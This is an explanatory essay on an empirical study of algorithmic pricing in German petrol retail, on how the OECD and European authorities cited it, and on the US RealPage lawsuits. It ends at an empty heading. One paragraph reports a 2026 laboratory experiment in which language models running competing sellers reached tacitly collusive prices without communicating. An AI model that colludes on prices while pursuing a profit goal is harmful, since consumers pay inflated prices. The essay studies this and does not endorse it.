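# Daniel Ershov's gasoline study and competition policy for algorithmic pricing

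## What the German gasoline study found and what it cannot show

Daniel Ershov is an economist at the UCL School of Management who works on digital technology and competition. He, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and Lei Xu wrote the first empirical study of what happened to competition when sellers in a real market adopted pricing software.

The gasoline study, a paper by four economists, examined petrol retailing in Germany. A pricing algorithm is software that recommends or sets prices using data on costs, demand and rivals' prices. Trade publications reported that such software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The paper circulated from 2020 and appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. Before it, the case that pricing algorithms might lead to collusion rested on theory and simulated markets.

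### Collusion, and why quick reactions help it

In explicit collusion, competitors communicate and agree to keep prices high. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut. Customers overpay in both cases, but cartel law covers coordination only if there is an agreement or, in the EU, at least a concerted practice, a looser kind of contact that stops short of a deal. It therefore does not cover tacit collusion, and it would not cover autonomous algorithmic collusion, which is tacit collusion that pricing algorithms reach without human instruction to collude. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that a company that adopts pricing software on its own initiative breaks no competition statute in most jurisdictions.

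Whether high prices can last without an agreement depends on how much a cheat stands to gain. Take two petrol stations that face each other day after day. Let C be each station's profit per period while both keep prices high, D the profit of a station that undercuts before its rival has reacted, and N the profit per period once both compete. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one euro earned next period. Keeping the high price for ever is worth C/(1 − d). Undercutting brings D once and N in every later period, which is worth D + dN/(1 − d). The high price holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives the condition

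d ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With C = 10, D = 18 and N = 6, the threshold is 8/12, or about 0.67. A station with d = 0.75 therefore keeps the high price, because doing so earns 40 in present value and undercutting earns only 36. If the rival needs two periods to notice, the station that undercuts earns 18 twice (the second discounted to 13.5) before its profits fall to 6 per period. Undercutting then earns 45 in present value, more than keeping the high price. If detection takes k periods, d raised to the power k must be at least 0.67 to sustain the high price. The minimum d is about 0.82 when detection takes two periods, 0.67 when it takes one, and 0.44 when it takes half a period. Software that detects price cuts sooner shortens the period of gain, so less patient sellers can sustain a high price.

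The condition describes only whether a high price can last once sellers reach it. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, recall the standard result that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game, including ordinary competition, so something else has to lead sellers to the high price.

The German retail petrol market is unusually well suited to tacit collusion. Since August 2013, every station has had to report each price change to a public database within a minute. Legislators wanted to help drivers find cheap fuel, and apps and navigation systems show them the prices. Stations can also use the data to see what their rivals charge almost immediately.

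### How the authors built the study

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, took minute-by-minute prices for 16,027 stations from the public database, covering January 2016 to December 2018. They averaged each station's weekday prices between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m., then subtracted tax and the wholesale price at the nearest refinery or storage area to get the station's margin. The margin averaged 8.3 cents per litre on a pump price of about €1.36.

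Stations do not disclose their pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues had to infer it from behaviour, a step they cover in a separate short paper, *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022). In the later form of the method, they track four markers at each station: how many times a day the price changes, how fast the station responds to a rival's change, how strongly its price follows crude oil shocks, and how strongly it follows local weather. (The 2020 and 2021 versions used three markers: the first two and the average size of a price change.) For each marker, they use a statistical test to find the structural break, the week when behaviour before and after differs most. Because a single break could have many causes, they count a station as an adopter only if at least two markers break within four weeks of each other.

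The 2021 version classifies 3,323 stations as adopters, and more than half of their breaks fall in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software supposedly came on the market. The changes were noticeable but modest. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six a day to nine, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. On a literal reading of the collusion condition, those ten minutes hardly matter, because nobody discounts the future much over an hour. If the software helped keep prices up, it probably did so more by detecting every price cut than by shortening the response time.

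Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those that do sit in denser areas and face more competitors than the rest. A plain comparison would confuse the effect of the software with the effect of whatever made a station want it. Ershov and his coauthors therefore use an instrument, a variable that shifts adoption but should not affect the station's margin in any other way. Their instrument is the share of the same brand's other stations that have already adopted. They reason that headquarters signs contracts with suppliers, trains staff and subsidises equipment for the whole network, without regard to conditions at any one station. On the 2021 estimates, a brand that went from no adopting stations to all of them would raise a member station's probability of adopting by about 65 percentage points. In plain regressions, adoption has a negligible effect on margins. The researchers expected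 this because selection would pull the plain estimate towards zero, but it means that the headline results depend on the instrument being valid.

The last step separates the software's effect on competition from its other possible benefits. Better demand forecasts or closer tracking of wholesale prices should help a station with no rivals as much as any other, while softer competition should help only stations that have rivals. The authors therefore treat each five-digit postcode as a market and compare the 2,094 postcodes that have one station with the rest. Within the 1,307 postcodes that have two stations, they compare markets where neither, one or both stations adopted. The journal version extends this comparison to markets with three stations.

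### The results, version by version

In every version of the study, margins rise after adoption, the rise comes from stations that have competitors, and in very small markets it appears only when every station adopts. The estimated size of the effect changed as the authors revised their method, and people who cite the study quote figures from different versions.

In the September 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) allowed up to eight weeks between the two breaks. They found that margins rose by 9% after adoption, and by 28% where both stations in a duopoly adopted. Their abstract limits the 9% effect to markets with more than one station. In the January 2021 version, they cut the window to four weeks and found increases of 9% for adopters overall, 11% for adopters with competitors, and 38% where both duopolists adopted. In 2023, Clark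 and Ershov summarized the then-forthcoming article and reported increases of roughly 15% overall and almost 40% where all stations in a two- or three-station market adopted.

The abstract of the published article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), describes the pattern without giving percentages. The figure closest in date is a 30% rise in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted algorithmic pricing. It comes from a talk Ershov gave to the Marketing Science Institute in July 2024 (MSI, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024).

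| Source | Markers; window | Margin, adopters overall | Margin, all stations in a small market adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, 2020 | 3; eight weeks | +9% | +28% (two stations) |
| Assad and colleagues, 2021 | 3; four weeks | +9% | +38% (two stations) |
| Clark and Ershov, 2023 | 4; four weeks | about +15% | almost +40% (two or three stations) |
| MSI, 2024 | – | – | +30% (two or three stations) |

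People citing the study sometimes mix up its versions. Bichler and colleagues, for instance, credit the 28% to the 2024 article. A fair way to cite the study is to say that margins rose by between 28% and 40% where all local rivals adopted algorithmic pricing, and to name the version.

These are percentages of the margin, not of the pump price. The 38% in the 2021 version is 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. It also rests on few markets. Of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets in that version, only about a hundred had two adopters, while 780 never had any and 390 never had more than one.

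After both stations in a duopoly had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to respond immediately to its rival's price cut with a cut of its own, but its tendency to follow a price rise did not change comparably. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted.

### Does the evidence point to collusion?

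Ershov and his coauthors interpret the results as showing that the algorithms learned, over that year, that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows. Both the working papers and the 2023 summary carry a disclaimer that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software firm they mention. The evidence that margins rose is stronger than the evidence for several of the later steps in the argument that the algorithms learned to collude.

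The study infers adoption from a break in a station's pricing behaviour, so it could mislabel a station that repriced more often because its rival had begun to do so. The authors argue that in most duopolies with any adopter, only one station showed a break, which would be odd if one station's break tended to cause its rival's. They also find that dropping the markets where both stations showed breaks in the same month leaves the results unchanged. The estimates also hold under a stricter two-week window and under a rule that requires breaks in both petrol and diesel prices.

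The instrument is harder to defend completely. If a brand's headquarters had reorganised its pricing in mid-2017, perhaps by creating a central pricing desk or changing its policy on margins, its stations would show structural breaks together. The method would record this as brand-wide adoption, and the higher margins that followed would look like an effect of software. The authors ran a placebo test in which they gave each station the adoption record of a randomly chosen other brand, and found no effect. This rules out nationwide trends but not changes within the station's own brand. Dropping all Aral stations made little difference, and neither did dropping Shell stations and their direct competitors, which matters because Shell had introduced a price-matching guarantee in 2015. The authors also used the local quality of broadband, which is unrelated to brand, as an alternative instrument.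 It too shows margins rising, which is reassuring, but in the 2020 version the estimates were about five times as large, which is a reason for caution.

The monopoly comparison is also less conclusive than the summary "no effect on monopolists" suggests. In the 2021 version, stations alone in their postcode gained 0.3 cents per litre with a standard error of 0.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of more than a cent. Adopters with competitors gained 0.9 cents, which lies inside that range. The contrast between one adopter and two in the same small market is stronger evidence against better forecasting as the explanation, since better forecasting should also have helped the lone adopter.

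The study also cannot show which software set prices at which station. The 2020 version centred on a2i Systems, a Danish supplier whose product a German trade magazine had presented as available to stations since the summer of 2017. By the 2021 version, the company had told the authors that it was never active in Germany. Other suppliers had German customers (Kalibrate had contracts with two brands), but the authors cannot tell whether two rivals that adopted pricing software used the same program or separate ones. Rivals who share a supplier might form a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common third party. That is the theory behind the American suits against RealPage. The law offers much less basis for a case against rivals with separate programs. Clark and Ershov therefore want authorities to take a census of fuel-pricing software.

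Not knowing how the software works also limits what anyone can say about how it learns. Programs that experiment with prices that lose money now, to learn which prices earn more later, have reached collusive prices in simulations. Programs that only fit past data and choose the best immediate reply cannot reach a collusive equilibrium, according to an older theoretical result that Ershov and his coauthors cite. The only supplier to publish details, a2i, described software that looked to them closer to the second type, although they argue that even such a program could sustain high prices if it plans a sequence of prices ahead.

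### Two explanations without collusion

Algorithms might set high prices simply because they are bad at competing. A program that explores too little can settle on a high price because it never tries a lower one that would earn more. The price then stays high without any threat of punishment for cutting it. Researchers still disagree about whether this explains the simulation results. Bichler and colleagues report work in which collusion disappears once the learning algorithms explore enough, and they add that there is little evidence that sellers use Q-learning, the method behind most of the simulations.

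The authors addressed this explanation directly in 2020, asking whether the algorithms were "unable to learn how to compete effectively" or had learned not to. They reasoned that incompetence should raise margins as soon as the software goes live, whereas learning to collude takes time. The one-year delay before margins rose therefore favours learning. So does the algorithms' quick response to price cuts, which a program that had merely stopped exploring would not be expected to develop. But the evidence for the delay is limited. Most adoption dates from mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so a typical market has perhaps six months of data with higher margins. Station owners may also have changed the software's settings as they got used to it, although one supplier says that 80 to 90% of them keep the defaults.

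The other explanation is that competent sellers can arrive at higher prices without colluding. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model sellers who differ in how often they can change prices and who choose rules for responding to rivals' prices instead of choosing prices directly. Imagine one seller who reprices once a week and another whose software reprices every hour and always sets a price just below the first seller's. The slow seller knows that cutting its price will win almost no customers, because the software will undercut it within the hour. So it sets a higher price than it would against another slow seller, and the fast seller prices just below it. Both prices end up above the usual competitive level. The equilibrium is competitive in the sense that each seller responds only to current conditions and does not reward or punish past conduct. MacKay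 (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treats this as a distinct harm to consumers that the usual focus on collusion misses.

The German evidence partly fits this model. A matching rule would produce prompt responses to price cuts, and Clark and Ershov liken the behaviour to either trigger punishment or price matching. But in the model a single fast seller is enough to raise prices, and German duopolies with one adopter saw no change (this is a mild test, because the speed gap between adopters and others was small). A matching rule also works from the day it is switched on, so it does not explain the year's delay. Learned tacit collusion accounts for more of the pattern than either rival explanation does, but prices alone cannot show whether a program cuts its price to punish a rival or to follow a matching rule. Only an examination of the program's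 code, or of its responses to test data, could settle that. The finding that competition softened where all local rivals adopted does not depend on the answer.

### Beyond German petrol

Fuel is a uniform product, its German prices are public within a minute, and most stations have few close neighbours. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2025), submitted to Canada's Competition Bureau, argues that algorithms amplify a market's existing tendencies. Concentrated markets with uniform products were prone to tacit collusion under human managers, it argues, while software tends to increase competition in markets with varied products and easy entry. This is a good reason not to apply a figure of 30 or 40% to hotels or online shops. The argument does not explain away the German result, because price transparency was in force for the whole study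 period and margins still rose where all rivals adopted.

The German data leave open whether rivals need the same software to raise prices, and the newest evidence on this comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put inexpensive language models from four providers in charge of four competing sellers in a simulated market, told them to maximise long-run profit and gave them no way to communicate. When all four sellers ran Claude, they captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The figure was 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and zero with GPT. Taken together, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets where every seller ran the same one, although the market where each seller ran a different model was significantly less collusive. None of these programs resembles what a German petrol station could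 buy in 2017, and the simulated market had no new entrants. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that buying software from separate suppliers would be enough to keep prices competitive.

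## How the OECD and European authorities have used the study

Europe's competition authorities had largely worked out their approach to pricing algorithms before the gasoline study first circulated in September 2020. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose Competition Committee brings national authorities together, featured the study prominently in a paper for a 2023 meeting. The German government and the European Commission did not mention the study in their papers for the same meeting.

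### Positions taken before the study

In a background paper for a June 2017 committee meeting, the OECD's staff asked whether authorities should revise the concepts of agreement and tacit collusion, and whether governments needed to regulate algorithms (OECD, 2017). The law firm CMS noted in *Algorithms and Collusion* that the staff acknowledged how theoretical their approach was and wanted a cost-benefit analysis before any regulation. In March 2019, an expert panel advising the British government, led by the economist Jason Furman, said the law might have to change if evidence appeared that pricing algorithms were coordinating by themselves.

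In November 2019, the French and German competition authorities, the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt, examined the question at greater length in *Algorithms and Competition*. They reviewed laboratory experiments in which pricing programs competed in simulated markets, and in many of these the programs reached some degree of collusion. Collusion is harder to reach in real markets, because conditions change while a program is still learning, competitors differ from one another, and a company may not tolerate long losses in the meantime. The two authorities therefore left open whether separate pricing algorithms were likely to align "by chance" under real market conditions. Ten months later, the gasoline study provided market data on that question.

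### How Article 101 treats pricing algorithms

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement requires a "concurrence of wills". A concerted practice requires less, but companies must still have some direct or indirect contact and knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. Each company must decide its own conduct, but it may adapt intelligently to its rivals' actual or expected conduct. Tacit collusion is therefore lawful under Article 101. Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position. Business at OECD, the committee that represents employers at the organisation, has pointed out that this prohibition can occasionally apply to firms that are collectively dominant.

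The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt distinguished three scenarios by whether and how competitors come into contact. In the simplest, people have already formed a cartel and use an algorithm to run it. Their example was Trod and GBE, which sold posters on Amazon's British marketplace. The companies agreed not to undercut each other and used separate repricing programs to carry out the agreement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled against them in 2016. An authority can prove such an infringement without examining the software, but it may still want to examine it because a program can disguise a cartel, for instance by varying prices when hardly anyone is buying.

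Matters are less clear when competitors have no direct contact but get their algorithm from the same third party. The two authorities distinguished alignment through code, where the supplier builds the same pricing method into every customer's product, from alignment through data, where it pools information from competing customers. Aligning prices through code would probably restrict competition by object, so an authority would not have to prove the effects. Pooling data would fall under the ordinary rules on exchanging information. In both cases, much depends on what the users knew.

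Two 2016 judgments of the European Court of Justice set the standard for when companies are liable for collusion through a third party. In *Eturas*, the administrator of a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies sent some of them a message about capping online discounts at 3%. Agencies could still grant larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as a record of systematically exceeding the cap. *VM Remonts* concerned Latvian companies whose bids for a public contract involved the same outside contractor. A company is liable for such a contractor's conduct if it directed the contractor's work, if it knew of the anticompetitive aim and meant to contribute,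 or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk.

A petrol station that buys pricing software receives nothing like the *Eturas* message and may not know which of its neighbours bought the same product. The European Commission argued in *Algorithmic competition* (2023), a European Union submission to the OECD, that companies should at least check whether a supplier uses their competitors' data. It also acknowledged that, as far as it knew, nobody had tested these principles in a case where shared software was the only link between competitors.

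The remaining case is competitors that each run their own algorithm and have no contact with one another. The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt thought that a program that only watches and reacts to rivals' public behaviour might have to count as intelligent adaptation, which is lawful. Programs might also signal to one another through price changes, but the authorities considered it too early to say which signals would be illegal. It was also unsettled when a company is liable for a program that has learned to collude. Some scholars would treat the program like an employee, making the company liable for what it does. Others would hold the company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care over an outcome it could have foreseen. The authorities concluded that Article 101 had been adequate for every situation they had considered, and that nobody could yet predict whether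 it would need to change.

The gasoline study is hard to place in this scheme because it cannot establish whether neighbouring stations used the same program or separate ones. It is evidence that competition softened, but an authority would need to know much more about the software to decide which part of the case law applied. If the programs were separate and reacted only to public prices, Article 101 would probably not apply to them, however much margins rose.

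### The OECD's 2023 note

For the committee's meeting in June 2023, the OECD's Secretariat prepared a background note, *Algorithmic Competition* (2023). It devotes a box to the gasoline study, under a heading that describes the study as evidence "suggesting algorithmic collusion". The box gives the 2020 version's figure of 28% for the rise in duopoly margins, although a later version with a figure of 38% had been available for two years. It mentions both explanations that Ershov and his coauthors considered, incompetent algorithms and learned collusion, then states that the paper "finds pricing algorithms can learn tacitly collusive pricing strategies".

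The authors interpret the margins and price responses they measured as learned collusion, which they did not observe directly. The box also leaves out their disclaimer that they have no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies they mention. The OECD reports their recommendation more carefully, saying that authorities should work to understand how algorithmic pricing affects competition in different settings.

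The OECD strayed further from the study in its introduction, where it wrote that the biggest threat seemed to come from several firms using software from the same third party, "as suggested by academic research into retail gasoline prices in Germany" and by American cases over hotel rooms and rents. The American plaintiffs do allege a shared supplier, but the German research does not support the OECD's claim. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition* (2023) makes the same association. It reports that third-party software inflated petrol prices and suggests that authorities identify markets where firms use such software. This is close to the census of fuel-pricing software that Clark and Ershov want, although they have not shown that sharing a program is the danger.

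The OECD was more cautious in the body of the note, where it wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that autonomous algorithmic collusion was a significant issue, and that it knew of no case. The first statement is fair, since one study of one country's petrol market cannot show how common the problem is. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because authorities have little ground for bringing a case over tacit collusion even where it occurs. Business at OECD also relied on the number of cases in its submission, which appears in the OECD's collection of summaries, *Algorithmic competition* (2023). It said that cases of algorithmic collusion, explicit or tacit, had not grown significantly since 2017, asked whether authorities were really missing anything, and warned against overzealous enforcement. The low number of cases gives some reassurance about explicit cartels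 but very little about conduct that the law permits.

The OECD saw one possible gap in existing law, which might not cover autonomous algorithmic collusion because the competitors never communicate. It considered the law sufficient where an algorithm helps people carry out an agreement, and it included software from a common supplier in that category. Respondents to a CMA public consultation had singled out the same exception and generally thought that existing law covered the other harms.

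The OECD described two ways of closing the gap. Legislators or courts could redefine "agreement" and "concerted practice" so that neither requires reciprocal communication or a meeting of minds. Or they could make companies directly liable for facilitating practices, meaning steps that make coordination easier, such as telling competitors what kinds of data an algorithm uses. Authorities now usually treat these practices as indirect signs of an agreement. A drawback of the second option is that some of these practices also give consumers or new entrants information that helps them make better decisions.

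The OECD is confident that existing law covers shared software, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's admission that the question is untested. The European cases the OECD could draw on do not settle the matter. According to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition* (2023), Spain's competition authority punished two estate-agency franchisors and several IT companies over a property-listing system that set minimum commissions and passed confidential information between competitors. The Spanish authority could show that the participants had made the system binding, which goes well beyond buying the same product. The OECD also recorded a French complaint that pricing software had allowed car manufacturers to coordinate the prices of spare parts, but the accused were cleared in November 2022.

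### Germany and the Commission

Germany's *Algorithmic competition* (2023), its paper for the same meeting, does not discuss the study, even though the study took place in Germany. The paper takes its three scenarios from the 2019 joint report, and it mentions the public system for reporting fuel prices only as an example of how algorithms help drivers find cheap petrol. It also repeats the 2019 report's conclusion that the law had been sufficient in the situations considered so far, and that it was not yet possible to predict whether it would have to change.

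This is defensible as a statement about enforcement, because the study identified no agreement and no company that had broken the law. But the joint report had left open whether algorithms could align in a real market, and by 2023 a study had examined that question in a market the Bundeskartellamt itself monitors. An authority that doubted the result could have explained why. The German paper is firmer about responsibility. Discussing Lufthansa, whose fares rose by 25 to 30% on average on some routes after its main domestic rival became insolvent, Germany maintained that using an algorithm does not relieve a company of responsibility for its prices. The French authority referred back to the joint report in 2023 and then discussed language models, where its main concern was the conduct of individual powerful firms.

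The Commission did not cite the study in its 2023 submission either. In a footnote, it reported a 2020 argument that autonomous algorithmic collusion was only a theoretical possibility, given the lack of empirical evidence. The footnote was out of date, however strong or weak one considers the gasoline study, because the study had been circulating for more than two and a half years when the Commission made its submission. The Commission added, however, that progress in machine learning made it unwise to rule out such collusion.

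The European Union also went further than Germany in discussing how the law might adapt. It reported a suggestion to widen the notion of communication, so that if two algorithms interact so often that each learns to decode the other and anticipate its reactions, an authority could treat the result as an arrangement between their owners. It also reported a more radical suggestion, to reconsider the case law that leaves tacit collusion outside Article 101. The European Union endorsed neither, but said any reform should follow the principle that conduct that is illegal offline should also be illegal when an algorithm carries it out. This principle does not settle how to treat algorithms that collude tacitly, because human managers who do the same are not breaking Article 101 either.

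At the delegates' meeting, the Commission's representatives acknowledged that they had no clear answer yet on how existing rules apply to algorithms that collude by themselves. The OECD recorded their tentative idea of *culpa in vigilando*, or fault in supervision, under which a company would be responsible for the collusive effects of an algorithm it had failed to supervise. Emilio Calvano, an economist who spoke at the meeting, found the idea useful but warned that companies can hardly anticipate what their algorithms will do.

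The Commission gave its most concrete guidance in its revised guidelines on horizontal cooperation agreements, adopted on 1 June 2023, which explain how it applies Article 101 to dealings between competitors. The law firm VBB, in *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), highlighted the term "collusion by code" for the clearly problematic uses of pricing tools. Business at OECD, commenting on the draft guidelines, explained the term as competitors' deliberate use of a common algorithm to coordinate their behaviour, as distinct from collusion that arises from the use of algorithms under certain market conditions. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), the Commission also warned that competitors who subscribe to the same pricing tool may be exchanging information unlawfully if the tool uses their commercially sensitive data.

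This guidance would do little against what the study describes. Prices at German petrol stations are public, so software can follow a rival's prices closely without confidential data. The CMA made explicit in its 2023 guidance that feeding public data into pricing software is legal. An authority would need to find something more, such as a software supplier that pools its customers' costs or sales volumes.

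### The 2025 note for the G7

The OECD wrote its 2025 note at the request of Canada's G7 presidency, using information available up to July of that year. The note does not cite the gasoline study, even though it describes a Canadian investigation into pricing advice for petrol stations. It calls tacit collusion between self-learning algorithms a "hypothetical risk" and reports that many authorities find the danger hard to judge because they lack cases. In 2023, the OECD had presented the study's German results as a sign that such collusion might already be occurring. The 2025 note mainly surveys G7 authorities' views, which may explain the change of tone, but it gives no reason for leaving out the market evidence.

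The German data bear on some of the doubts it lists. Authorities said that algorithms would need a long time to learn, perhaps at a loss, and that companies may be too different from one another to coordinate. German margins rose after a one-year delay, which suggests that the learning period, if that is what it was, need not be prohibitive. The objection about differences between companies is stronger outside petrol retailing, where products are less alike.

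For the EU, the OECD listed the 2023 guidelines, a data and technology unit the Commission set up that year, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms may use data from the businesses that sell through them. The OECD named no Commission investigation into autonomous algorithmic collusion. In June 2025, Germany's Bundeskartellamt began a technical dialogue on AI and competition with experts from companies and associations. The OECD found that most G7 authorities were still gathering information and that few had brought cases over pricing algorithms. Its main example of a government suing over shared pricing software was the US Justice Department's action against RealPage.

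## US lawsuits over shared pricing software

The American lawsuits involve competitors that bought pricing software from the same supplier. The German data cannot show whether any two petrol stations did so. In October 2022, tenants began suing RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), a nonprofit that favours strong enforcement, lists later suits over another rent-setting program, pricing at casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, and health insurers' reimbursements. In each case, the plaintiffs alleged a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes.

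### What a plaintiff must show

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American cartel law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing between competitors as illegal per se, so the plaintiff need not prove harm to competition. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm against the benefits.

Tacit collusion does not violate section 1. The Supreme Court calls it conscious parallelism and says it is "not in itself unlawful". But cartel members rarely put their agreements in writing, so courts may infer an agreement from parallel conduct together with "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. One such factor is conduct that would hurt a company if it acted alone, such as raising prices while demand is falling. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 *Twombly* decision, plaintiffs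 have had to make an agreement plausible in the complaint before they can demand the defendants' internal documents. Most rulings on pricing software come from this early stage, when the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true.

Conduct against self-interest is harder to use as a plus factor when the suspicious act is buying software. Harrington (2024) points out in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* that a company that raises its price alone loses customers, but a program that predicts demand better can pay for itself even if no rival buys it.

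In a hub-and-spoke case, the plaintiff can easily prove each customer's contract with the supplier, but must also show that the customers, or spokes, agreed with one another. Lawyers call this link the rim of the wheel. The Supreme Court accepted an indirect link in *Interstate Circuit* (1939). A cinema operator had sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all of them as recipients and demanding minimum ticket prices. The Court held that it was enough that the distributors knew they were being invited to act together and went along, even without proof that they had talked to one another. Plaintiffs apply the same reasoning to software. If each landlord gives confidential data to a supplier knowing that its rivals do so too, and then follows prices calculated from the pooled data, a court may infer that each joined on the understanding that the others would.

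Sharing data can also violate section 1 without any agreement on prices. The American Antitrust Institute cites the case against Agri Stats, which collects information from pork, chicken and turkey processors. A federal court in Minnesota let the Justice Department and six states proceed with their claims, although the case did not involve a pricing algorithm. The legal risk is greatest when the information is detailed, confidential, about future plans or traceable to a particular company.

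### How RealPage used landlords' data

RealPage's software collected data from its customers' buildings every night. Some of it was public, such as advertised rents. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), the confidential data included the rents tenants paid after discounts, lease expiry dates, and the number of people who had viewed or applied for a flat. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage used competing landlords' data both to train its models and as a direct input when calculating the rent for a particular flat or floor plan. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but RealPage allegedly made this slow and difficult and encouraged them to accept recommendations automatically.

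Tenants alleged in their first complaint, filed in California, that landlords had agreed to let RealPage's software set their rents and had used it to stagger lease end dates, so that fewer flats would come onto the market at once. A RealPage executive had answered, when asked what part the software played in rising rents, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly."

In December 2023, a federal court in Tennessee handling tenants' cases from around the country refused to dismiss the main one. The law firm Cohen & Gresser's *Mandatory vs. Suggested Pricing* (2025) explains that the tenants had adequately alleged parallel conduct, because landlords changed their pricing strategies after adopting the software and raised rents during a downturn, against their own interest. The judge gave most weight to the landlords' sharing of data. Each had given RealPage confidential information knowing that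 the company required the same from competitors and would use all of it to recommend rents. But the judge chose the rule of reason, so the tenants would have had to prove harm to competition at trial.

A year later, a federal court in Washington State allowed a similar case against RealPage's competitor Yardi to proceed and treated the alleged arrangement as illegal per se. Cohen & Gresser note that the judge did not require the tenants to allege that the recommendations were binding. Both courts accepted that pooling data through a supplier can support a claim, but they differed on how much harm the tenants would have to prove.

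The Justice Department had already filed statements of interest, in which the government advises a court on the law, in both cases. In a third statement, the department wrote that the courts' treatment of algorithms in price-fixing cases had "tremendous practical importance". It sued RealPage in August 2024, and ten state attorneys general were co-plaintiffs by the time it amended the complaint in January 2025.

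### What the settlements require and leave open

RealPage and the Justice Department agreed on a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The department wrote in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) that the settlement would end both the use of competitively sensitive information to set rents and practices that align competitors' prices.

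RealPage's software may no longer use other landlords' confidential data to calculate a rent. The company may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases, and the models may not use them to distinguish areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also stop discouraging landlords from rejecting the software's recommendations. The Department of Justice said RealPage would also accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's case against the landlords.

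In February 2026, the American Antitrust Institute identified several weaknesses in the proposed text. A landlord may still enter information it has gathered about its rivals, and the software may use it. In a city with a few large landlords, this exception could restore much of the pooled data. The definitions were also ambiguous. The ban on using other owners' data could be read to cover every property except those of the landlord receiving the recommendation, or only properties whose owners did not license the software. Under the second reading, RealPage could have continued much as before. The institute thought the first reading was probably intended but asked the department to clarify the wording.

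Its broader objection is that a supplier can coordinate prices without any confidential data. Suppose RealPage recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord could safely raise rents by 10% because it would expect its competitors to have received similar advice. Restricting the use of confidential data would not prevent this. The example assumes that landlords know enough about their competitors' recommendations to rely on them, and a court would still want a plaintiff to prove that they do.

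RealPage paid no fine in the settlement, which did not resolve whether the company had broken the law. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that RealPage consented without a trial or any admission.

The tenants' federal class action against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators also ended without a trial. The Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 that Strupp (2026) described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. One legal expert told Strupp that the deal was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. The deal leaves open whether other courts should apply the per se rule or the rule of reason.

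Some state cases continue. North Carolina's was still active when the federal judge approved the Justice Department's deal with RealPage, according to WSOC-TV. RealPage has argued that the deal makes the states' claims moot, and a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Some landlords have also settled, including LivCor, which agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). The District of Columbia's suit against RealPage and several landlords was set for a jury trial on 29 March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

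The settlements also leave open how much the software raised rents. *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, cites an estimate by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim that landlords' common use of RealPage raised rents by roughly 1.5%, or $30 on a monthly rent of $2,000. Calder-Wang and Kim also found a benefit, since buildings with the software raised rents more in booms but cut them more in slumps. Doane and colleagues argue that landlords gain little from coordinating when most flats are full, because a nearly full building cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rents. They add that sharing occupancy data might even intensify competition, in which case the settlement would do harm. Their conclusions come from their own model, and two of the paper's four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

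### The Las Vegas hotel case

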